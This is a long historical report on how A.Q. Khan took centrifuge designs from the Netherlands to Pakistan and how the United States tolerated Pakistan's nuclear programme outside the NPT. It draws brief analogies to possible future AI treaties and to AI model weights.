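# The A.Q. Khan network and the cost of tolerating a nuclear holdout

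## The nuclear treaty, the states outside it, and the claim being tested

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s on the Dutch side of URENCO, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He took its centrifuge designs home and built the plant that gave Pakistan material for nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, he and a circle of suppliers, brokers and front companies, known as the A.Q. Khan network, sold the same technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed to the sales in February 2004.

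Pakistan never joined the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of the bomb. The United States knew about Pakistan's programme from the late 1970s and for most of the 1980s chose not to punish it. Khan's sales therefore bear on the wider question of how much harm comes from letting a capable state stay outside an agreement that limits a dangerous technology. Governments may one day face that question over artificial intelligence. No AI treaty exists yet, though people have started to draft them.

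### What the treaty's members traded

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons.

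In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the treaty's other members promise not to make or accept nuclear weapons, or seek help making them. They also accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps account of their nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that none of it goes to weapons.

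In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI obliges all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it thinks extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Article III.2 bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing bomb-usable material, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material involved. The rule applies whether or not the buyer has signed the treaty. Pakistan had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so it is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and a member that sold it a centrifuge plant without safeguards would be in breach.

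However, the clause leaves a good deal out. Ordinary industrial goods that happen to suit a centrifuge plant are not "especially designed" for one, and the clause mentions material and equipment but not drawings or advice. The treaty also doesn't list the items it covers. Exporting governments drew up the first such "trigger list" in 1974, according to Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Article III.2 binds only members, so an exporting state outside the treaty has no obligations under it.

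### The three that stayed out

The NPT now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. They are holdouts, states with nuclear weapons capability that stay outside the treaty meant to limit it. North Korea differs because it signed the treaty, then left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Four Nuclear Outlier States*.

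The three states outside the treaty broke no promise by building nuclear weapons. For this reason, Perkovich (2004), in *Strengthening non-proliferation rules and norms*, grants them the sovereign "right" to their weapons, but he still holds that their position outside the rules undermines global security. They also cannot easily join, because the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states means they would have to disarm first. Moving the cut-off would take an amendment approved by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board.

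Toleration here means knowing of a holdout's programme and declining to impose the penalties available. Israel is the clearest example. Miller and Scheinman's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* reports that in 1969 Washington secretly agreed to accept the "nuclear facts on the ground" while Israel pledged not to test or declare a weapon. India fits the definition less well. It exploded a device in 1974 under cover of a power programme that Canada and the United States had helped. Washington responded by organising stricter export rules among the supplier countries and passing a 1978 law that ended American nuclear cooperation with India. More sanctions followed India's 1998 tests, then faded as Washington looked for allies after September 2001. The United States later agreed to cooperate with India's civilian nuclear programme, and the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation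 Treaty* reported fears that this would look like disregard for the NPT. India thus faced penalties for about three decades before its bomb was accepted. Washington treated Pakistan the most erratically of the three, imposing and lifting penalties according to what else it wanted from the country.

Miller and Scheinman wrote in late 2003 that American officials opposed new nuclear weapons everywhere, but how strongly depended on whether the government was friendly and whether it could conceivably attack the United States. None of the three holdouts looked like a threat, and opposition that was "rarely sustained" turned into tacit acceptance. The National Security Archive (2010), in its introduction to declassified Carter-era papers on Pakistan, likewise concludes that other priorities "can and do trump nonproliferation objectives". It cites both Israel and Pakistan as examples of how hard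 it is to stop a determined country, especially an ally.

The holdouts' arsenals are small next to those of the United States and Russia. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states and about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. According to The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*, India has 190 warheads and Pakistan 170, together about 3 per cent of the total. But Khan sold the means of enriching uranium and a bomb design, not warheads.

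### What an enrichment plant does

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, a lighter isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using their very small difference in weight.

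A gas centrifuge does this by spinning a gaseous uranium compound at enormous speed in a tall cylinder. The heavier isotope drifts towards the wall and the lighter one gathers nearer the centre. One machine improves the mix only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas forward and sends the poorer gas back. It takes thousands of machines to produce enough material for one bomb in a useful time, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005).

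Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons if the operator sends the gas through more stages, or through the same ones again. Most of the separation is already done by the time the uranium is suitable for a power station. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms. To get from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. Paul Leventhal, the founding president of the Nuclear Control Institute, told the Council on Foreign Relations that any state that can make enrichment centrifuges can enrich uranium to weapons grade.

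The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of enrichment effort. The number of units a job needs depends on how much product the operator wants, how enriched it must be, what the plant starts from and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the waste. By this measure the split is less lopsided than in the count of atoms, but well over half the work of making bomb material still goes into enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel. Analysts rate centrifuges in SWU per year. A plant's annual output is that rating multiplied by the number of working machines, which excludes unassembled parts. Dividing the SWU needed for a bomb's worth of material by that output gives roughly how many years the plant needs.

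This makes enrichment awkward for the NPT. Article IV lets a member own an enrichment plant as long as inspectors monitor it. Robichaud observes that a state can meet all its obligations and still be "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon".

### The case for relaxed toleration

This report tests the claim that tolerating a few holdouts did little harm, because the treaty survived and most states stayed non-nuclear. Considerable historical evidence supports that claim.

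In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build them. Since that test, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. Robichaud, who recounts this history, attributes the limited spread to security guarantees for allies, tighter export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and above all a norm that led most governments to stop wanting nuclear weapons. He writes that the controls "held up surprisingly well", even against Khan's network.

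He is the closest thing to a named advocate of the claim, but he defends the regime as a whole and does not argue that indulging Pakistan was harmless. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, goes further, writing in *Atomic Obsession* (2009) that the spread of nuclear weapons so far has had "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible, consequences". The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* makes the same case at greater length. On this view, new nuclear states have used their bombs to flatter themselves or deter enemies, and the real damage has come from efforts to prevent proliferation, chiefly the 2003 Iraq War, which killed well over 100,000 people. Mueller adds that strenuous pressure can make a threatened government want the bomb more.

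Together, these arguments make quite a strong case for tolerating Pakistan's bomb. Pakistan's leaders wanted the bomb so badly that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister who started the programme, talked of eating grass to get it. Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and got it. The technology later leaked, but of the network's three known state customers, only North Korea has nuclear weapons today. A defender of toleration can argue that the United States accepted a bomb it could not have prevented and gained a useful ally.

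Christopher Clary's 2005 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the same events as "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever". This does not strictly contradict Robichaud, because a control system can work well for fifty years and still have its worst failure during that time. But the number of nuclear-armed states is a flawed measure because it leaves out any country that has bought the means to enrich uranium but has not built a weapon, and those means were most of what the network offered.

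The claim that "the treaty survived" also needs qualifying. Its legal obligations stand, as the UN's disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu stressed in May 2026, and nearly every state is still a member. But she was speaking after the third five-yearly review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, a result the conference president called "disastrous for this regime". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a main cause was a sentence saying that Iran, one of Khan's customers, can never seek nuclear weapons. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which could not work without Israel. The 2022 conference failed because of Russia's war in Ukraine, not because of holdouts. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds strong rhetorical support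 for the treaty but weak follow-through, which seems a fair description of its condition.

People who think about AI draw opposite lessons from this history. Robichaud tells them not to despair if the first AI rules look too weak, because the nuclear rules took three decades to become strict. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. One of its notes says that the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down but that non-signatories got the bomb anyway. It argues that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a superintelligence ban that failed as rarely as the NPT would still be too weak.

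An AI holdout would have different goods to pass on. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable code and chips. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy much of what the original does without access to its weights.

### What it would take to refute the claim

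Refuting the claim requires showing that toleration led to harm, not just that Khan did something terrible. That argument can fail in three places.

The claim requires onward transfer, the passing of technology from a holdout or people inside its programme to a third party. Nobody disputes that this happened in Pakistan's case, since Khan confessed and Libya handed over the goods. We need to measure how much further the purchases took each buyer than it would have got alone, because a transfer does little harm if the recipient cannot get the centrifuges to work.

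The claim also requires that the technology left Pakistan because the programme lay outside the treaty, which is hard to show. Miller and Scheinman, who had only press reports of the transfers, called them "arguably" intrinsic to Pakistan's non-NPT status. They also gave the best counter-example, France, which stayed out of the NPT until 1992 but joined the suppliers' group from the start and accepted its limits on exports. They note, too, that the NPT does not explicitly forbid a non-nuclear-weapon member to help another state get the bomb, so membership alone would have left a gap. Much of the network's business also ran through treaty members. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya, and a German ship carried them.

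On the other hand, a programme outside the treaty has no inspectors counting its material, and it has to buy its equipment secretly. Clary traces Khan's enterprise to such a secret purchasing network. If he is right, holdout status is linked to onward transfer mainly through the habits and contacts a state acquires by buying secretly, and the legal permission to export matters much less.

Finally, the claim requires that a tougher policy would probably have stopped it. "Tougher" could mean forcing Pakistan to abandon enrichment altogether. It could also mean accepting the bomb but strictly policing what left the laboratory, which would have demanded much less of Pakistan. These policies need to be judged separately, and at different dates, because a measure that might have worked in 1975, when the Dutch already suspected Khan of spying, could have been useless ten years later. The National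 Security Archive papers contain some evidence for each side. The Carter administration largely succeeded in curbing Taiwan's weapons programme. With Pakistan, senior State Department officials rated their prospects "poor" in March 1979, even with the best mix of incentives and penalties. When the American envoy Gerard Smith asked the British, French, Dutch and West Germans that November to take a harder line, he found "little enthusiasm". CIA analysts had already raised the danger of onward transfer, speculating in July 1979 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq.

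## How Pakistan obtained centrifuges outside the treaty

Pakistan first planned to make its bomb from plutonium, which reactors produce and a reprocessing plant separates chemically from the spent fuel. According to the National Security Archive, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India, and his government began negotiating in 1973 to buy a reprocessing plant from a French firm. India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. That September, Khan wrote to Bhutto from the Netherlands and offered his help. His offer opened a second route, through enriched uranium, which did not depend on one foreign government agreeing to sell a whole plant.

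### Khan at FDO and Almelo

Khan moved to Europe in 1961 and trained as a metallurgist in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he joined the Physical Dynamic Research Laboratory (FDO), a subcontractor of URENCO's Dutch partner. His job was to help strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance to be there, but his employers let him go back many times.

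In late 1974 the Dutch partner assigned Khan to translate German documents on two advanced centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2. The job gave him 16 days of unsupervised access. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of the British government's file on the affair, adds that Khan spent several days in the site's "brain box" and that people saw him carrying a writing pad around the production area. It also reports that FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and that he was later found to have asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him.

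All three URENCO governments had to approve any outsider's access to the project, but nobody asked them about Khan. The Dutch later forced a security officer into retirement over this. The vetting rules were also inadequate, because officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see material useful for making a bomb. Nobody reviewed Khan's position after India's nuclear test gave a Pakistani engineer a new reason to take that material home. The British file contains no sign that he joined FDO in 1972 intending to steal anything.

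In January 2006, the Dutch economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, defended his predecessors by telling the lower house of parliament that nobody had regarded centrifuges as a proliferation threat until the early 1970s. But as *Part 1* notes, the United States had pressed the Netherlands to classify the technology in the 1960s, partly because it feared a foreigner would obtain the designs.

### What he took with him

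FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975, and on 15 December he left suddenly for Pakistan. Laufer writes that Khan took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Pakistani Nuclear Program* (2018) dates his return a year earlier, which does not fit the Dutch and British accounts of his removal from enrichment work in 1975.

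Speaking for the Dutch government, Brinkhorst told the Tweede Kamer that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints, only his knowledge and his contacts among URENCO's suppliers, and had reconstructed the machines from what he knew. He cited Khan's repeated requests for missing details afterwards. Farah Karimi, a Green Left member, replied that the IAEA had found drawings in Iran that matched what Khan took from the Netherlands. Brinkhorst denied that the agency had any such evidence.

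His argument is weak, because someone who has the drawings for a machine can still need help to build it. Khan may have been asking for tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that documents do not fully convey. He also lacked some documents. The National Security Archive notes that he never got the Dutch designs for preventing the vibrations that made centrifuges crash, so his engineers had to solve that problem themselves.

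Pakistan probably based its first machines on German ones. Laufer traces the P-1, Pakistan's first centrifuge model, to the German G-1, and its successor, the P-2, to the G-2. But Khan may also have seen the plans of a Dutch machine, the 4-M. Dutch investigators wrote in a secret 1979 report, quoted on the website Kernenergie in Nederland (2004), that FDO had probably developed manufacturing methods for the 4-M and that Khan could have seen the drawings. Elsewhere, the website states as fact that he obtained parts of the 4-M technology, which is a stronger claim than the quoted passage makes.

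Neither version shows that Pakistan used the Dutch design. Laufer gives no source for the German origin, but it fits Khan's translation job, which gave him access to the G-1 documents. A German origin is therefore more likely, though some Dutch contribution remains possible.

### A laboratory of his own

Khan started work in 1976 under the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Munir Ahmad Khan (no relation). The two did not get on, and Krepon (2012) writes in *The Battle of the Khans* that A.Q. Khan found it hard to work under Munir "or anybody else". In July 1976 Bhutto gave him control of uranium enrichment and his own organisation, the Engineering Research Laboratories, at Kahuta. General Zia ul-Haq, who overthrew Bhutto in 1977, renamed the organisation after Khan in 1981, and it became known as Khan Research Laboratories (KRL).

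Pakistan now had two rival nuclear organisations. The commission pursued plutonium and later developed the country's first nuclear weapons, while KRL enriched uranium. Krepon, drawing on a history by the former Pakistani officer Feroz Hassan Khan, says that Zia played the two directors off against each other, siding with each in turn. The rivalry was still bitter in 1998, when both organisations wanted to run Pakistan's first nuclear tests. A.Q. Khan reportedly wrote to the prime minister calling the commission's team "carpenters and blacksmiths", but the army chose the commission.

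This arrangement left the country's main nuclear agency with little say over its enrichment plant. Secrecy probably weakened financial control too. KRL bought abroad through diplomats and middlemen to hide its orders from foreign officials, and this would also have made the orders hard for Pakistani auditors to trace. Laufer reports that by the mid-1980s Khan was ordering twice as many components as Pakistan's own programme needed. Either nobody outside the laboratory compared its purchases with its needs, or somebody did and allowed the excess.

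The arrangement was also fast. KRL first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, twenty months after Bhutto set up the laboratory, though it did not produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon until the mid-1980s.

### Buying a plant one part at a time

Pakistan had begun seeking centrifuge equipment before Khan left FDO. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters. Inverters change the frequency of an electricity supply, and a centrifuge plant needs them to drive its motors at very high speed. Ordinary factories use them too, so they are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and weapons applications.

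Export controls of the time handled such goods badly. Inverters fell outside the NPT's supply rule because they were ordinary industrial equipment. National officials judged each export separately, so an official reviewing a single order could take an inverter for harmless electrical equipment and not realize it was meant for an enrichment plant. The buyer could make the purpose even harder to detect by ordering through an intermediary.

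Philips, the Dutch electronics company, sold spare parts for cooling machines to a chemical firm in Islamabad. Brinkhorst told the Tweede Kamer that Philips believed the firm was the real user, and that no one asked until much later whether it was a front.

Van Doorne Transmissie of Tilburg sold Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes for centrifuge casings in 1976, according to a US diplomatic cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*. The Dutch government had reported the sale to parliament without naming the seller, and a law student worked out who it was. Khan himself visited the firm's factory. Dutch investigators later examined URENCO's suppliers and found one company and one person to prosecute. The courts convicted one of them and acquitted the other.

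*Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), part of a 1978 Foreign Office file, reports that the British firm Emerson refused to give up a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters believed to be for Pakistan's nuclear programme. Frank Allaun, an MP, had already warned the Department of Trade. The wording of the specifications suggested a nuclear use, but the British government still had to find out whether its export controls covered inverters.

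Britain then brought inverters under licensing. The official reply in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) names another firm involved in the contract, Weargate Engineering, and describes a separate shipment to Pakistan that August as a common industrial power supply. Whatever that shipment contained, the National Security Archive concludes that British officials acted too late to stop Pakistan from obtaining inverters, and that Pakistan soon learned to copy them.

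British officials had expected to do little more than slow the programme down. The Foreign Office thought Pakistan already had the technology to make inverters, and in *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) it treats delay as perhaps the best available outcome. Delay was still worthwhile because Pakistan would take much longer to make inverters than to buy them, as a confidential note in *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) points out.

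But a British ban would achieve little if the order moved to another country. The Department of Industry therefore listed the countries that could supply the order instead of Emerson, and *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a plan to approach their governments too. Officials also did not want Emerson to lose business to foreign competitors for no benefit.

Pakistan was apparently still looking to buy two years later. Emerson told the Department of Energy in 1980 about a possible new order for Pakistan, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). Emerson had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to supply the goods, though it knew the sale would look bad. If the order was for Kahuta, Pakistan's home-made inverters were perhaps not yet good enough or plentiful enough, and the British ban may have delayed Pakistan longer than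 is generally thought.

In the 1970s, governments were adding items to their control lists after Pakistan had started buying them. They later closed part of this gap. Brinkhorst described a "catch-all" rule that lets officials refuse a licence for an unlisted item if they have signs of misuse.

### Why Washington was watching for plutonium

In an August 1974 estimate, which the National Security Archive discusses, American intelligence analysts accepted that a country might secretly build a centrifuge plant but thought it "highly unlikely" that this could happen without the United States getting some sign. They did not consider that the sign might come too late. They updated the estimate on 18 December 1975, three days after Khan left for Pakistan. They now thought that Pakistan could have a nuclear device as early as 1978, but they based that date on plutonium rather than centrifuges.

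Analysts had some good reasons to focus on plutonium. It was central to existing arsenals, and Pakistan was trying to buy a reprocessing plant. The purchase was a single large contract with a friendly government, so it was easy to watch and possible to block. Centrifuge technology was secret, so analysts may have trusted that it would not leak, and by some accounts they thought Pakistan incapable of using it. They had made a similar mistake in the early 1960s, when they expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and it used uranium.

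Three weeks after Khan enriched uranium, a CIA study of 26 April 1978 concluded that even a very crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". The study also concluded that the odds of a Pakistani explosive programme would "sharply diminish" if the French sale collapsed.

France did cancel the sale that summer, under American pressure. By then Pakistan's secret buying was already well advanced, and Butt had been asking for inverters nearly three years earlier. A defender of toleration therefore can't blame the cancellation for driving Pakistan to buy in secret.

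British customs officials were the first to notice a pattern of suspicious purchases, in 1978, and the British government quietly began urging other supplier countries to block them. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, finds that American intelligence took several months to catch up with what the British were telling it. In September 1978 State Department officials still believed that a centrifuge programme was technically beyond Pakistan and that strict supplier controls could defeat it. By January 1979 American intelligence had reversed both judgements, concluding that Pakistan had "probably acquired all the technology" critical to running the plant and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work.

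### The Dutch decisions not to arrest Khan

Dutch officials had the best opportunity to stop Khan, in 1975, when he was still in the country and under suspicion. Frits Veerman, his colleague at FDO, had warned managers about him. In the Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), Veerman says he was told to burn letters and keep quiet. The party has campaigned for Veerman and is not a neutral source, but nobody in the 2006 debate denied that he had given warnings.

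Piet Hein Donner, the Dutch justice minister, told the lower house of parliament that a security official at the economics ministry had Khan removed from centrifuge work in 1975, and that a limited inquiry then found no grounds for further action. He said that suspicion was not enough to prosecute, and that hard evidence came only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project came to light. Veerman's warnings had never reached the prosecutors.

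The Dutch may have lacked the evidence for a trial, but they could have warned their partners or watched the suppliers Khan knew. Instead, Khan kept visiting the Netherlands and using intermediaries to ask URENCO staff and contractors for more information. In Hansard's *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W* (1980), the MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach. She replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the breach's significance.

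A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Donner said a retrial had seemed pointless, since Pakistan would not extradite Khan and nobody knew exactly where to send a new summons. Krista van Velzen of the SP objected that Khan had since returned to the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission. By then an arrest could no longer have kept centrifuges from Pakistan, though it might have disrupted Khan's later sales.

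Dutch inaction may also have been at the request of the United States. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said on Dutch radio in August 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) dates the requests he described to 1975 and 1986. According to Rediff (2005), he added that the Dutch security service had asked his ministry not to act in 1975. If he was right, the United States was responsible for Dutch inaction from the start and began tolerating Pakistan's program before it had an enrichment plant.

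Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, traces the claim to an earlier *New York Times* report, from December 2004, which said the CIA had twice held the Dutch back, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s. Laufer states as fact, without giving a source, that this happened in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The accounts agree on the number of requests but not on when the first one came, and only Lubbers's account covers the time when an arrest would have mattered most.

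Lubbers also sounded less certain than the headlines suggested. "I think the American intelligence agency put into practice what is very common there," he said, meaning that it preferred to follow a suspect and collect information. After reading the transcript, Donner told parliament that Lubbers had only been speculating and that the intelligence services did not deal with economics ministers in 1975. The second claim is unconvincing because the economics ministry was then responsible for requesting security checks on URENCO staff, and one of its own officials had Khan moved. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, said the Dutch security service knew of no CIA request to let Khan go, but would not say whether the two services had discussed Khan at all. The US State Department declined to comment, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

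A CIA study from April 1978 counts against the 1975 date because it overlooked centrifuges. If the agency had already been following Khan to learn about Pakistan's plans, its analysts should have known about them, unless the officers following him withheld what they learned. A request in 1979 or later is easier to believe, because by then Washington knew what Khan was building.

American officials did face that choice later. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until 2001, told the *Los Angeles Times* (*A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*) that Washington had debated whether to act or keep watching, and could have stopped the network as it then knew it "at any time". His account makes an earlier request more plausible, but it is not evidence that the CIA made one.

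## How the United States tolerated the programme and what it asked in return

Congress had already passed a law against such projects when American intelligence recognised the centrifuge plant at Kahuta. The Symington amendment of 1976 banned economic aid, military aid and export credits to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting full IAEA inspection. On paper, the ban also covered countries that delivered the technology to others, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* explains. The Glenn amendment of 1977 set the same penalties for trade in reprocessing technology and for exploding a nuclear device or transferring one.

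### The first cut-off

The Carter administration had already quietly stopped aid to Pakistan once, in September 1977, over the French reprocessing plant. In October 1978, after France cancelled the sale, it offered to resume aid. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, that the offer assumed Pakistan had no intention of developing a nuclear capability, according to the National Security Archive. Four days later, Joseph Nye of the State Department told Senator John Glenn that Pakistan appeared to be trying to acquire centrifuges.

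In January 1979 a committee of the National Security Council decided not to invoke the Symington amendment because it thought Pakistan was too important. By March the evidence was too strong to avoid applying the law. The State Department's legal adviser found a clear violation but suggested not telling the Pakistanis immediately, to allow time to develop a strategy. Washington announced that it was cutting off aid on 6 April 1979.

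The penalty was mild. It stopped new aid commitments, but money already committed kept flowing and food aid continued, as the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads* notes. The committee had agreed to do no more than the law required. Two weeks later the American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, unsuccessfully offered to restore aid if Pakistan kept enrichment to a research scale and accepted safeguards on reprocessing.

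Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on non-proliferation, argued in June that Washington should not acquiesce, whatever Pakistan did. He wrote that the United States had already made an exception for Israel, and that a second one "would drain most of the consistency out of your nonproliferation policy". Carter noted that he agreed, but by then his State Department was moving towards acquiescence.

### "No-test/no-transfer"

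In a cable of 6 June 1979, the State Department conceded that the policy had "reached a dead end", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Officials no longer thought they could reverse Pakistan's enrichment work, so they turned to preventing a nuclear test. They also worried that Pakistan might help other Muslim states develop an "Islamic bomb".

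That July, the CIA warned that offers of money and political support might tempt Pakistan's leaders to share sensitive equipment with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq, even if they were unwilling to hand over nuclear explosives. The analysts were right about Libya, but they were thinking of friendly Islamic governments, which left out North Korea. They also expected a decision by Pakistan's leaders, not a business run from a laboratory.

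By September these fears had led officials to what they called a "no-test/no-transfer" approach. Pakistan could in effect keep its plant if it did not explode a device or pass the technology on. Anthony Lake, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed that Western aid donors jointly press Pakistan to accept. If that failed, he wrote, Washington could either resume its pressure or waive the Symington amendment in exchange for Pakistan's agreement. Officials had therefore written down the main terms of the bargain Reagan later struck more than three months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. They had thought of it because they were running out of other ideas, and the invasion then made it much more urgent.

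In October 1979, Shahi told Vance that Pakistan would not make nuclear weapons or help others make them, and that the "present government" would not test one. The State Department wanted the testing pledge to cover any later government under General Zia as well.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly told him that to win Pakistan's support the United States would have to provide more weapons and, "alas", stop letting non-proliferation decide security policy. In January Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. The White House asked Congress for a waiver that would last as long as Pakistan did not test a nuclear device, but did not get it. In April 1980 the CIA reported that officials in Islamabad thought Washington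 had become "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability".

### The waiver of 1981

Senator Larry Pressler recounts in his book *Neighbours in Arms* that a clause added to the Foreign Assistance Act in December 1981 let President Reagan exempt Pakistan from the Symington amendment if he found it in the national interest. An aid programme worth $3.2 billion over six years followed, and the deal included F-16 fighter-bombers. The exemption ran until 30 September 1987.

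Congress kept a condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. When Senator Mark Hatfield asked Secretary of State Alexander Haig whether the administration would really stop it, Haig replied, "In all probability."

Because the waiver set aside the Symington amendment as a whole, it also waived the penalty for delivering enrichment technology to others. The Glenn amendment still covered the transfer of a complete nuclear device, but neither law now carried an automatic penalty for selling centrifuges abroad, which Khan's network later arranged. The only remaining barrier to such sales was whatever the president demanded of Zia in person.

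### Walters and the general's word

According to Shultz's memo *How Do We Make Use of the Zia Visit* (1982), Zia assured Washington in 1981 that Pakistan would not manufacture nuclear weapons, would not transfer sensitive nuclear technology, and would not "embarrass" the United States while receiving aid. Both sides took the last promise to rule out a nuclear test, but they left open what else it ruled out.

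In the spring of 1982 American officials found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres for a nuclear device. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to see Zia in July. Walters told him that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" of Pakistani agents ordering weapon parts in several countries, and that the law obliged the administration to tell Congress. Zia denied everything, but the next day he conceded in conversation that the information "must be right", while insisting that his written reply would call it a "total fabrication". Walters cabled that Zia was either ignorant of what his agents were doing or a "superb and patriotic liar". He took Zia's response as a way of saving face and a hint that the purchases would stop.

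The purchases continued. Walters returned in October with drawings of weapon designs that showed Chinese influence, and warned that aid was in "grave jeopardy". Zia gave his "word of honor" that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear device, and asked for the best American radar warning equipment for his F-16s.

At the end of the meeting, Zia said that agents of an unnamed country had offered King Fahd of Saudi Arabia a nuclear device for $250 million, and that he had advised the king not to touch it "with a barge pole". Nothing in the record confirms the story, but Washington was relying on Zia's promise not to share nuclear technology, and he had just described a market for it.

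### The condition Reagan set

George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, prepared Reagan for Zia's visit to Washington that December in a memo dated 26 November 1982. He reported "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances to us". He listed dangers of letting the programme continue, including an Indian or Israeli attack and an arms race, and said Washington could not exclude the "eventual transfer of nuclear technology or weapons by Pakistan to unstable Arab countries".

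Shultz gave Reagan three options for what to tell Zia. Reagan could say that the United States would end aid and arms deliveries if Pakistan continued its weapons work, violated safeguards, reprocessed fuel without them, or transferred sensitive nuclear technology. He could say that Congress would end the aid and that he would be virtually unable to save it. Or he could say only that such acts would "seriously jeopardize" the relationship. Shultz recommended none of them. Critics of the third option warned that it would encourage Zia to think Washington was not serious and would rescue him from Congress if necessary. The intelligence agencies believed on balance that Zia would choose the bomb over American aid if he had to, but that he might well expect never to have to choose.

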